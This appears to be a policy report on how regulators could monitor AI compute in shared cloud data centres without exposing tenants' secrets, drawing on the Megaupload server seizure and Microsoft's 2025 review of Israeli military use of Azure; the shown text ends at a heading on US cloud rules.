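# Monitoring AI computing in shared clouds without exposing the customers' secrets

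## Shared AI data centres: who rents, who operates and who can see what

AI developers train and run their models in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips and the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. Many developers own little of this infrastructure and instead rent computing power ("compute") from a compute provider, also called a cloud provider, which often also rents to other customers in the same building. A customer that runs its own software on the provider's hardware is a tenant, and the other customers there are its co-tenants.

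Governments want to know who is using large amounts of compute, because the most capable AI systems ("frontier" systems) require a great deal of it to build. A cloud provider can answer part of that question from its own records. Answering the rest would require someone to inspect a customer's software or data, and in a shared data centre, careless inspection can also expose information belonging to other customers, such as a hospital or a bank.

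### The parties

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Some of the largest sites have a single tenant. For example, Epoch AI lists only Anthropic as a user of Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, it lists the owner, SpaceXAI, as well as Anthropic and the software company Cursor. SpaceXAI also trains frontier models, so Anthropic is renting from a competitor there. A tenant who rents from a competitor has to worry about what the provider can see, as well as about thieves and regulators.

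The chip maker (NVIDIA in many data centres) has no part in the rental, but its designs limit what one tenant can see of another. The tenant also has its own users, who type questions into its product. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) distinguishes the user from the developer, who writes the software, and the operator, who runs the machines. The user has to trust both, and often does not know who the operator is. The last party is the regulator, which here can also mean a court, the police or an export-control office.

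Some AI developers will not keep a separate provider. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* describes Anthropic's early talks to lease up to one gigawatt of capacity directly from a data-centre developer, as part of an effort to rely less on cloud companies. When an AI developer operates its own chips, a regulator has no independent provider to question about it.

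### What tenants share, and what they don't

A typical AI server holds eight chips. Large customers rent whole servers by the hundred or thousand, often as "bare metal", where the tenant's operating system runs directly on the hardware. *CoreWeave*, a review of the cloud provider by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that nearly all of its customers rent whole servers. CoreWeave never puts two customers on one server, and it restarts each server from a clean state before the next tenant gets it. Because tenants don't share servers, the barrier between them is in each server's network card, which contains a small separate computer running software that controls which traffic may reach the server.

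Other providers put a virtual machine between the tenant and the hardware. A program called a hypervisor gives each tenant what looks like a computer of its own, and the provider can start, copy and move virtual machines far more easily than physical ones. Tenants have less privacy from the operator, however, because in a standard set-up the hypervisor manages the virtual machine's memory and can therefore read it, as Gloria Z explains. A tenant can prevent this by using a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator.

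Several tenants can also share one chip, in three ways that differ a good deal in safety:

- In time-slicing, the chip alternates between the tenants' jobs. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025), a test suite for shared chips, notes that this gives no guarantee of isolation.
- NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs several programs side by side on one chip. A fatal error in one program brings down the others running with it, which is why *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) calls it unsuitable for separate users.
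- Hardware partitioning cuts the chip into as many as seven parts. According to NVIDIA, each part has its own path through the memory system, so one tenant's job cannot disturb another's.

Frontier training rarely involves chip sharing. *Flex-MIG* (2025), a system for scheduling work on partitioned chips, leaves out large language models and long training runs because they already fill a chip or need many at once. Partitions suit small customers, and NVIDIA recommends them to researchers who would otherwise have to rent a full cloud instance. An inspector who copies the memory of a frontier developer's server therefore gets only that developer's data, while a copy of a partitioned chip's memory could include the work of seven customers.

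The frontier developer does share the network, the electricity and often the storage system with its neighbours. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), which reports tests of 25 of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, describes the network as shared "almost by definition". Providers keep tenants apart on it with settings that determine which machines can see each other. At one company the settings were wrong, and the testers could list 532 machine names and connection points, some of which identified other customers. Power is harder to partition. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, tens of thousands of chips could speed up or slow down together and change the whole site's consumption by tens of megawatts.

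### Telemetry

Providers automatically collect telemetry, which is data on how their hardware is working, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and cable errors. They use it mostly to find failing parts before a month-long training run crashes. Telemetry contains no customer files, but it shows when a tenant is busy and how busy it is, which makes it an obvious source of data for a monitoring scheme. It is also a possible side channel, an unintended signal from which an outsider can work out something private.

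Telemetry can expose sensitive information about a provider's customers. Nanos and colleagues found that one provider had given all its customers a dashboard that drew on a common store of readings, and that the access key behind the testers' dashboard gave access to every customer's readings. The other tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the test took place. The testers could see how hard each tenant's chips were working, what the tenants had called their projects, and how many requests their AI models were answering. A regulator that asked providers to pool such readings would create a larger store of the same kind.

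Telemetry also leaves a lot out. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (2025) assumes that providers know little about what a workload (a computing job) does or how long it will last. The fullest proposal for using providers as a checkpoint is *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), in which Heim, Fist and colleagues say that bills and basic technical readings are probably enough to estimate how much compute a large job used and whether it was training a model or serving users. A provider cannot tell what kind of data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

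### The secrets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards, so developers usually guard the weights more closely than anything else.

Training data may be secret because it was expensive, like a licensed newspaper archive, or because it concerns people, like a hospital's scans. Code and training methods include a model's internal design and the recipe for training it, such as the proportions of mathematics, program code and ordinary prose in the training data. A good recipe may fit on a page, and a rival could use it immediately. Users' prompts differ because a leak harms people who never signed a contract with the provider, such as a patient who described a symptom or a lawyer who pasted in a draft agreement.

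Usage data can also reveal commercial secrets. A rival who learned that a developer had kept 20,000 chips busy without a break since June could guess that a large model was on its way, and roughly when. Developers guard this information, and an official table of exact figures would be worth a lot of money. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of electrical power. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million chips (counted as equivalents of NVIDIA's H100).

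CoreWeave lists proprietary models, regulated data and confidential business logic as the sensitive assets that its data security protects. The list omits commercial facts such as the size and date of a training run. Compute monitoring would expose these first, because the provider already has them in its own bills and readings.

### Four kinds of oversight

An authority can make a one-off request to the provider about a named customer or event, usually under a warrant or similar power. Under periodic reporting, the provider or the tenant submits the same facts at fixed intervals, or whenever a tenant crosses a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal limit, without access to the customer's data or code.

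A spot check is an inspection of a workload, chosen at random or on suspicion, to see whether it matches what the tenant declared. Heim and colleagues compare such selective checking to tax audits. They think spot checks may be enough for less risky activities, with continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

In continuous auditing, instruments or people stay in place so that findings stay current. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. It calls for automated monitoring of whatever changes fast, alongside periodic reviews and reviews after major events. A similar arrangement is now under negotiation. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that the heads of both companies have offered to admit outside evaluators, and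 that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton sets conditions for this. However, those evaluators would work inside the developer and see little of what other tenants do in a provider's data centre.

### One building, three tenants

A hypothetical data centre has three customers. An AI developer rents 8,000 chips in whole servers for 90 days. A hospital rents eight servers as virtual machines to analyse scans, and one slice of a partitioned chip for a small assistant that answers patients' questions. A start-up that reads invoices for shopkeepers rents another slice of the same chip. The country's law requires developers to notify the regulator of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the AI developer has not notified it of any.

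*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 study of how to check on exported chips, gives the sum a provider would do: *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) multiplies the chip's peak speed by the share of that speed actually used, the seconds of activity and the number of chips. With a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and 40% use, the developer's total comes to

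$$10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \times 8{,}000 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{25}.$$

That total looks like a violation, but it is equally consistent with the developer's claim that it trained three separate models of about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations each, all under the limit. The regulator needs to know whether the chips worked on one job or three, but it doesn't need to know anything about the hospital or the start-up, whose slice did one 56,000th of the developer's work at the same rate of use.

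| | AI developer | Hospital | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off request about the developer | Its contract, the number of chips and the dates | Nothing, if the provider answers from the developer's account alone | Nothing, on the same condition |
| Quarterly reports on every customer | The scale and timing of its training | How much it spends on AI | Its growth from quarter to quarter |
| Spot check | Whether the servers run one job or three; possibly code and weights in memory | Patients' questions, if the inspector opens the shared chip | Its code and its customers' invoices, if the inspector opens the shared chip |
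| Continuous auditing | Every start, crash and restart | The hours at which patients seek help | Something close to a live sales chart |

A reporting threshold would empty the hospital's and the start-up's cells in the second row, and limiting a spot check to the developer's own servers would empty their cells in the third. Neither change would hinder the regulator's purpose. The developer's column is harder to empty, because the check that would settle whether the developer's account of three small models is true also brings an inspector closest to the weights. The milder measures would not disprove that account.

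Each kind of oversight also has gaps. A request helps only when someone already suspects the right customer, and a spot check misses jobs that have already ended. Reports from one provider miss a developer that splits its work between several, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests a platform on which providers share information. That would close the gap, but providers would learn about their competitors' customers.

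### Why neither side can simply give way

A regulator can't easily rely on self-reports, because a false one looks just like a true one. Heim and colleagues point out that developers have growing incentives to obscure their results, and Brundage and colleagues cite the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries. A more basic problem is that self-reports come only from developers that choose to report, so the regulator learns nothing about tenants that don't.

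A leak is permanent, because nobody can recall a copied file of model weights or make a patient's exposed question private again. Brundage and colleagues want much deeper access for auditors but accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. However, a company can also call an embarrassing finding a trade secret to keep it hidden. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. That concern may well be sincere, but an outsider cannot tell without seeing the material.

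Epoch AI finds that a lot of AI compute goes to users other than the top developers, so monitoring every tenant would mostly collect information about companies that frontier rules don't cover. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports the objection that even identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy law, and doubts that monitoring the content of their work at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Heim and colleagues propose monitoring only customers whose compute use exceeds a high threshold. Finding those customers requires measuring everyone's compute use, but providers already do this for billing, and the hospital and the start-up lose no privacy unless the provider shares their figures.

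## Megaupload: what happened to other customers' files when the servers were seized

When an authority acts against someone in a data centre, innocent customers can lose access to their files as well as their privacy. In January 2012 the United States shut down Megaupload, a file-hosting company that it accused of piracy on a huge scale, and people who had stored lawful files there could no longer reach them. The criminal case was unrelated to AI oversight, but the suspect's data and the bystanders' data were stored together on rented servers, and a court spent years considering who had to separate them.

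### The raid

Megaupload rented its servers from several hosting companies. One of them, Carpathia Hosting, supplied 1,103 servers holding about 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) of data, according to its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012). Perry reported in *Company* (Associated Press, 2012) that this included the data of up to 66 million users, who had signed up with Megaupload and not with Carpathia.

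On 19 January a court in Virginia unsealed an indictment of Megaupload and its founder, Kim Dotcom, for copyright infringement, money laundering and racketeering. The authorities seized the company's domain names, froze its money and searched the Carpathia servers. The government and Carpathia disagreed about whether the servers had also been seized. The United States (2012) told the court that it took them offline for about a week, copied selected data and left the machines where they were. Copying all 1,103 servers would have taken about 22,000 person-hours, or 20 hours per server. Carpathia called this a seizure, and added that Canadian police had physically removed other servers in Toronto.

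On 27 January prosecutors wrote that they had finished, and that the hosting companies could start deleting data on 2 February. The files still existed, but users could not get at them. Megaupload had lost its web addresses and the money to run its service, and Carpathia had cancelled its contract with Megaupload. Carpathia could not log in to Megaupload's systems, so it could not hand out the files and could only delete them.

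### Who should pay for the servers

Carpathia Hosting would normally have wiped the servers and rented them to someone else. It kept the data because several parties wanted it preserved, which cost the company $9,000 a day. In March it asked the court to make the parties take the servers and compensate it. Failing that, it asked to have its costs reimbursed, or else to be allowed to delete everything after a short period for copying.

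Megaupload was willing to take the servers, saying it needed the data for its defence and for its customers. The government objected, and didn't want the servers itself. The Motion Picture Association of America, which represents the film studios, also objected, but wanted the data preserved for possible lawsuits. SiliconANGLE's *Carpathia Seeks Government Help In Retaining Sized Megaupload Files* (2012) reported that at a hearing in April, the prosecutor Jay Prabhu said Carpathia was in no way innocent, because it had earlier received subpoenas about Megaupload.

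Judge Liam O'Grady told everyone involved to negotiate a way to preserve the data and let innocent users retrieve theirs. The talks made some progress on preservation but none on retrieval.

### Kyle Goodwin's motion

One of those users was Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high-school sports in Ohio and had paid 79.99 euros for two years of Megaupload's premium service. He kept a second copy of his footage on a hard drive, which failed within days of the raid. He could no longer make the highlight reels that four sets of parents had agreed to pay him for, to send to college recruiters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took his case.

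In May 2012, Goodwin asked for his files back in *Brief of Kyle Goodwin in Support of His Motion*. He relied on the racketeering statute, which lets outsiders claim property that a defendant has to forfeit, and on Rule 41(g) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets a person harmed "by the deprivation of property" ask a court to return it. He argued that the government knew Megaupload stored other people's files, so it should either have warned those people in time or preserved the data and arranged for its return. He wanted the court to set up a procedure for all innocent users, or appoint a technical expert to do so. He said only the government could release Megaupload's frozen money.

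The United States replied that it had nothing of Goodwin's to return. It had checked its copies and found none of his videos, and courts had read Rule 41(g) as covering only property in the government's possession. It didn't object to him getting access, and suggested that he hire a forensic expert and reimburse Carpathia. It refused to release the frozen money because, after a conviction, such money usually goes to the victims of the crime. It said he could sue Megaupload or Carpathia for breach of contract if he had lost business.

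These alternatives were little help to Goodwin. The government itself called finding and copying his files "inordinately expensive", and he ran a small business. On the option of suing, Computerwoche reported that a government lawyer reminded the court of Megaupload's terms of service, under which customers had no warranties and stored data at their "sole risk". The same lawyer proposed treating users as unsecured creditors, who could ask for their data once the criminal case was over.

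In October 2012 O'Grady rejected the racketeering ground and ordered a hearing on Rule 41(g), saying he couldn't decide without evidence. Goodwin wanted the hearing to examine how the government had considered third parties when it planned the shutdown, and what restoring access would cost. The government wanted it to cover only whether Goodwin had a property interest in his files. Megaupload also asked to take part, and argued that it was the proper party to access the servers under federal and state privacy laws, which limit who may open or disclose customers' data (Megaupload, 2012).

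The hearing had still not taken place in April 2017, when Kyle Goodwin asked a higher court to order O'Grady to rule (Goodwin, 2017, *Petition for Writ of Mandamus on Behalf of Kyle Goodwin*). The appeals judges refused. They acknowledged the long delay but did not find "that the district court has refused to adjudicate the matter" (quoted in TorrentFreak, *Appeals Court Won’t Help Megaupload User to Get His Files Back*).

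### What became of the data

Some of the data was already gone by then, because LeaseWeb, a Dutch company that also hosted Megaupload, had wiped its servers in February 2013. Dotcom complained in Complete Music Update that LeaseWeb had deleted petabytes of data without warning, although Megaupload's lawyers had repeatedly asked it not to.

Carpathia moved its servers into its own storage and switched them off. QTS, a data-centre company, bought Carpathia in 2015 and inherited the servers and the cost of storing them. That August QTS (2015) asked the court for permission to dispose of the machines, since nobody had used them in three years. The government again declined to buy them or take responsibility, as TorrentFreak's *US Govt. Denies Responsibility for Megaupload’s Servers* reported. QTS also warned that many of the disks would probably fail, so the files Goodwin had asked for could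 be lost if the servers stayed in storage.

Disks at a third host, Cogent, started to fail. TorrentFreak (2017) reported that in March 2017 O'Grady allowed their repair on condition that nobody, including Megaupload, could open them without his permission.

In the latest public statement about the users' files, EFF said it had not been trying to retrieve them since 2020. There is no public sign that Goodwin got his videos back. Dotcom, the main defendant in the criminal case, has still not been extradited. On 1 July 2026, according to Courts of New Zealand's *Dotcom v Minister of Justice & Anor* (2026), New Zealand's Court of Appeal dismissed his challenge to his extradition, and he has since applied to the Supreme Court for leave to appeal. Users who followed the government's suggestion to wait for the case to end would have been waiting for more than fourteen years.

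### Raids that hit co-tenants

Goodwin was a customer of the suspect, but two other FBI raids harmed co-tenants who had no dealings with the suspect. In April 2009, agents investigating an alleged telephone fraud took equipment from Core IP Networks, a data-centre company in Dallas. Its chief executive said about 50 businesses lost access to their email and data. One of them, Liquid Motors, which managed stock lists for car dealers, went to court within a day, but the judge declined to order the return of its servers.

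In June 2011 the FBI raided a data centre in Virginia where the Swiss company DigitalOne rented out servers. DigitalOne's chief executive said the agents were after one customer but took three whole enclosures of machines, which served dozens of customers. The affected services included Instapaper, which stores articles for people to read later. Its owner, Marco Arment, warned users that the FBI presumably now had a complete copy of his database, including what they had saved.

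### Separating what a warrant covers

US rules on warrants let investigators copy a whole storage device and sort through it later, because they often can't tell which files are relevant until they have looked. The danger is that investigators could use a warrant for one person's data to read the data of everyone else on the device.

The leading case is *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing*. In 2004 federal agents had evidence that ten baseball players were using steroids, and they got a warrant for those players' records at the company that ran the league's confidential drug tests. The warrant required computer specialists to separate the relevant files, but the lead investigator looked through a directory with the results of hundreds of players and used it to pursue more of them. The government relied on the "plain view" doctrine, which allows officers to use evidence of other crimes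 they come across during a lawful search. On a computer, that can cover every file somebody opens, rather than just the items lying in view as in a house.

The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, upheld orders to return the other players' data. In 2009 it also laid down rules for future digital searches:

- The government should give up any reliance on plain view.
- Specialists or an independent third party should separate the data, and specialists should tell investigators nothing about what falls outside the warrant.
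- The search method should look only for what the warrant covers.
- The government should return or destroy the rest.

A year later the court reissued its opinion and moved these rules into a separate opinion by its chief judge, Alex Kozinski, so they became advice instead of binding rules. Courts have followed it selectively. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Schesso* (2013) that a warrant can be valid without such precautions. Vermont's supreme court decided in 2012 that a judge may require a separate team to screen the data, but may not make the police give up the plain view doctrine. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and therefore the Megaupload case, had been less protective, holding in *United States v. Williams* (2010) that a warrant to search a computer allows at least a quick look at every file.

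In October 2012, Goodwin's lawyers cited Kozinski's advice when they asked O'Grady to unseal the Megaupload warrants. They hoped to learn "what steps, if any, the government took" to tell the court how much it planned to seize (quoted in Techdirt's *EFF Files Motion To Have Court Release Seizure Warrant In Megaupload Case*, 2012). No American court has made an independent screener a general requirement, so a regulator that wanted one for AI data centres would have to write it into its own rules.

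### Loss of access and exposure

Goodwin lost access to his files, but if the government's account is right, no investigator ever saw them. The baseball players didn't need their test results, but they had been promised confidentiality, and in 2009 newspapers published several names from the list. A court could order the government to return the records, but that wouldn't undo the exposure.

Protecting customers' files from exposure can make them more likely to be lost, and vice versa. The United States made this point against Goodwin, calling his positions inconsistent. His brief warned about searches that expose "countless individuals not implicated in any criminal activity", but he also complained that the government had not taken his data and kept it safe for him. These positions conflict only if whoever holds the data can also read it, and that isn't always the case. Carpathia stored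 25 petabytes that it couldn't open, and O'Grady's order for the Cogent disks preserved data while denying everyone access to it.

Continuous auditing of AI data centres would harm tenants mainly by exposing their data. An auditor's instruments can read a server's memory or activity while the server keeps running, so the tenant may notice nothing, whereas Goodwin found out when he couldn't log in. Rule 41(g) would help an exposed tenant very little, because the tenant would still have its data but would have lost its secrecy. Protection against exposure therefore has to be in place before the audit begins.

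Much of the Megaupload case does not apply to AI oversight. The prosecutors had charged the tenant with crimes and wanted to shut it down, while an AI regulator would mostly check companies that nobody suspects and would want their services to continue. Frontier developers also usually have whole servers to themselves and can afford backups and lawyers. But it would still be unclear who pays when a regulator orders a provider to preserve a tenant's data as evidence. The provider could not rent out the machines holding that data, and AI servers are far more expensive than the ones Carpathia had to store.

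An AI developer's users could end up in the same position as Megaupload's. If a regulator froze the developer's cloud account, a hospital with its own servers in the same building could keep working. But a clinic that used the developer's model over the internet would lose the model the same day, along with any records it had stored with the developer, even if no inspector had touched them.

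## Microsoft and the Israeli military: investigating a customer without reading its data

In 2025 Microsoft investigated a customer of its cloud platform, Azure, without opening any of the customer's files. Journalists had reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft searched its own records about the customer, found support for part of the report and switched off some of the services. A few months earlier it had investigated the same customer and reported no evidence of misuse. Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service, so it needed no warrant, and it decided for itself what to examine and publish.

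### Two reports and two reviews

The allegation was already public in February 2025, when the Associated Press published internal Microsoft figures in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). By March 2024 the Israeli military's use of AI services from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the army used Azure to compile phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance, which it then transcribed and translated. Other leaked records, described in +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, listed dozens of army units that had bought Azure services, including Unit 8200, Israel's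 counterpart to the US National Security Agency.

In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. It did not mention the ministry's files on Azure itself, although interviews and documents would not have shown what was in those either. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) noted in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that the company neither named the outside firm nor published its report.

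On 6 August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a more specific account, based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit used it to store recordings of millions of calls. By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan airstrikes and to find grounds for arrests. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

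### How the August review worked

On 15 August Microsoft announced a new review, citing "additional and precise allegations". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which had technical help from a consulting firm.

The investigators were not allowed to open the customer's content. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Microsoft president Brad Smith described this as company policy for such investigations (Smith, 2025). He cited Microsoft's own privacy commitments, though US law also limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, neither Covington nor the outside consultants had access to the ministry's content.

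That left Microsoft's business records, which Smith said included financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, "among other records". He did not say whether the other records included telemetry, which reveals more about a customer's activity than a bill does but less than the customer's files do.

The investigators compared these records with The Guardian's reporting. On 25 September, Smith announced that they had found evidence supporting "elements" of that reporting. He named two, the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft told the ministry that it was disabling certain subscriptions (the accounts under which a customer orders and pays for services). It also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms.

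News reports made the finding sound stronger than it was. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press story, said the review had determined that the military was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. Smith wrote that Microsoft had evidence about storage and AI services and wanted to ensure nobody used its services for mass surveillance, but he did not write that the review had found such use.

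### What the records could establish

| Question | Could business records answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who was the customer, and what terms had it accepted? | Yes, from the contract |
| How much did it store, and in which country? | Yes, from storage bills |
| Which AI services did it use, and how heavily? | Yes, from bills |
| Which military unit owned the data? | Partly: internal data linked some subscriptions to Unit 8200, but the leaked total for the Netherlands covered the whole military |
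| What was in the files? | Only by inference, or from what employees had written about them |
| Whose calls were they? | No |
| What did the army do with them? | No |

A storage bill shows how much data a customer keeps, but not what kind. The journalists equated 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours of audio, or 57.5 megabytes an hour, but that conversion holds only if the files are audio. The same space could hold roughly four million hours of high-definition video, or several backup copies of a much smaller dataset.

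The volume of stored data can still hint at who is being recorded. Before it used Azure, Unit 8200 could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine. If 50,000 suspects had produced 200 million hours of calls since early 2022, each would have been on the phone for about three hours every day. That is hard to believe, so a store of this size would suggest that the unit was recording the general population. But the inference holds only if all the data is calls and belongs to Unit 8200, and the storage figure doesn't establish either condition.

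Bills for AI services narrow down what a customer could be doing. A signals-intelligence agency that pays for a great deal of transcription and translation is probably processing speech, and an investigator could reasonably suspect interception. But the bills would look much the same if a court had approved every wiretap. Microsoft's terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians, so whether the ministry had broken them depended on whose calls it was processing.

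Emails and chat messages are the most revealing business records, because employees may describe a customer's work in them. The leaked documents recorded Unit 8200's plan to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top-secret material. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the project was but could easily guess. They had heard that the unit was running out of server space and that the files were audio.

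### After the cut-off

Microsoft could switch off particular subscriptions and leave the rest running, so the ministry kept most of its services, including cybersecurity. Switching off only some subscriptions also made the measure easy to evade, because the military could move the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop this.

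The recordings had probably been moved by then. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relayed a Guardian report that the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes, and that the data had been hastily moved out after the August article. The Guardian's sources thought it might have gone to Amazon's cloud. Berger (2025) recounted in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that Israeli officials said the unit had made backups before it lost access and that the army's operations had not suffered.

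The transfer led to a separate complaint. In a statement carried by The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, alleged that Microsoft had helped the ministry move the data out of Europe and opened its review only after European regulators could no longer seize or audit the data. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reported that the complaint cited allegations by Microsoft employees. The Irish Data Protection Commission said in December 2025 that it was assessing the complaint, according to Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025). The review began nine days after the article, but nobody has published a record of when the data moved, so the public dates don't show whether the transfer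 came before the review.

Microsoft could have kept a copy of the files without reading them, as Carpathia did with Megaupload's servers, but it has not said that it did. If it didn't, an authority with the power to open the files would now have to find them on another company's machines.

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left along with several managers responsible for governance. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Microsoft's global management had investigated the subsidiary's work for the ministry, and that Microsoft France had taken charge of the Israeli office. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* said the inquiry had examined whether local employees told headquarters everything they knew about how the unit was using Azure.

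EFF, Amnesty International and other groups asked in May for the investigation's findings. Microsoft closed the case in June with a short summary, which says Covington's findings had not changed since September and doesn't mention the departures. The summary gives little detail about those findings, so outsiders cannot check which records the investigators based them on.

The summary also lists five changes:

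- Microsoft will strengthen its review of national-security contracts before it signs them.
- It will look again at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, presumably because someone with a foreign government's clearance may know things they cannot tell headquarters.
- It will periodically review its acceptable-use policies and reconsider what should trigger extra checks, particularly in conflict zones.
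- It will give employees more guidance on those policies and on when to raise questions.
- It has opened a channel through which employees can report misuse of its technology anonymously.

These measures are meant to bring in information earlier, from the customer before it signs a contract and from employees afterwards. None of them gives Microsoft a new way to look at customer content.

### Did Microsoft need the journalists?

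Some observers took the case as proof that a provider can enforce its terms without reading its customers' data. Berger argued that technology companies can now restrain state surveillance where courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to the security services, though he worried about how well placed companies are to judge. EFF called the decision a positive step. Microsoft cut off access 50 days after the newspaper article of 6 August, and nothing suggests that it read any recordings, which fits the observers' view.

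Others stress that Microsoft did not find the misuse itself. The advocacy group IPJC (2026) objected in a shareholder proposal that The Guardian had identified it when Microsoft's own human-rights checks had not. Smith came close to conceding this when he thanked the newspaper and wrote that its outside sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The events before 6 August fit this view just as well, since Microsoft had years of bills and correspondence and had already completed one review, but had reported nothing wrong.

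The August article was more useful than earlier press coverage because it specified a unit, a country, an amount of storage and a type of file. An investigator could check those details against the Dutch storage bills. In February the Associated Press had quoted an officer who said that Azure held material from mass surveillance, but 12 weeks later Microsoft reported no evidence. Its May review had mainly examined whether its technology had harmed people in Gaza, which storage bills could not show.

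The privacy rule also explains only part of the failure in May. Some of The Guardian's best evidence came from Microsoft's own files, which the company could have read without opening customer content. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says the May review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least". If so, a more thorough search of the same records might have turned up the project months earlier. It still could not have shown whose calls were in the files or what the army did with them. Microsoft depended on people inside Israeli intelligence who were willing to talk to reporters for that information.

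### Checking a purpose from a bill

Business records are more informative when a workload's purpose is already public. In December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch data-protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians must apply for Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reported that the groups relied on technical logs from a whistleblower, which they said linked Microsoft's Dutch servers to the app's security and log-in functions. Because the app's purpose is known, a log connecting it to a server reveals a good deal about how the customer is using that server, whereas the purpose of Unit 8200's storage was not public.

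The investigation concerned one customer's account, so it exposed none of Azure's other customers. The leaks revealed information about the ministry, including which units had bought which services and how their use rose during the war. The ban on opening content protected the ministry but not the Palestinians in the recordings, who had no agreement with Microsoft.

An AI regulator that saw only business records would be in much the same position as Microsoft. It could tell that a tenant had rented 8,000 chips for 90 days, and it could check a specific tip about that tenant against the bills. But to enforce a ban on a particular use, such as training a model to design weapons, it would need someone else to tell it what the chips were being used for. In Microsoft's case, 11 people spoke to journalists about a project that had run for more than three years. A secret training run could be over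 in three months, with far fewer people knowing its purpose and no one outside the company noticing it.

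## United States rules on renting AI chips through the cloud

Microsoft decided for itself what to examine and publish about its customer. Since 2023 the US government has tried to make compute providers report on their customers, focusing mostly on foreign customers and especially Chinese ones. The rule now in force depends mainly on who rents the chips and how many they rent. Under an earlier proposal, the government would also have collected the dates and size of individual training runs.

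### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

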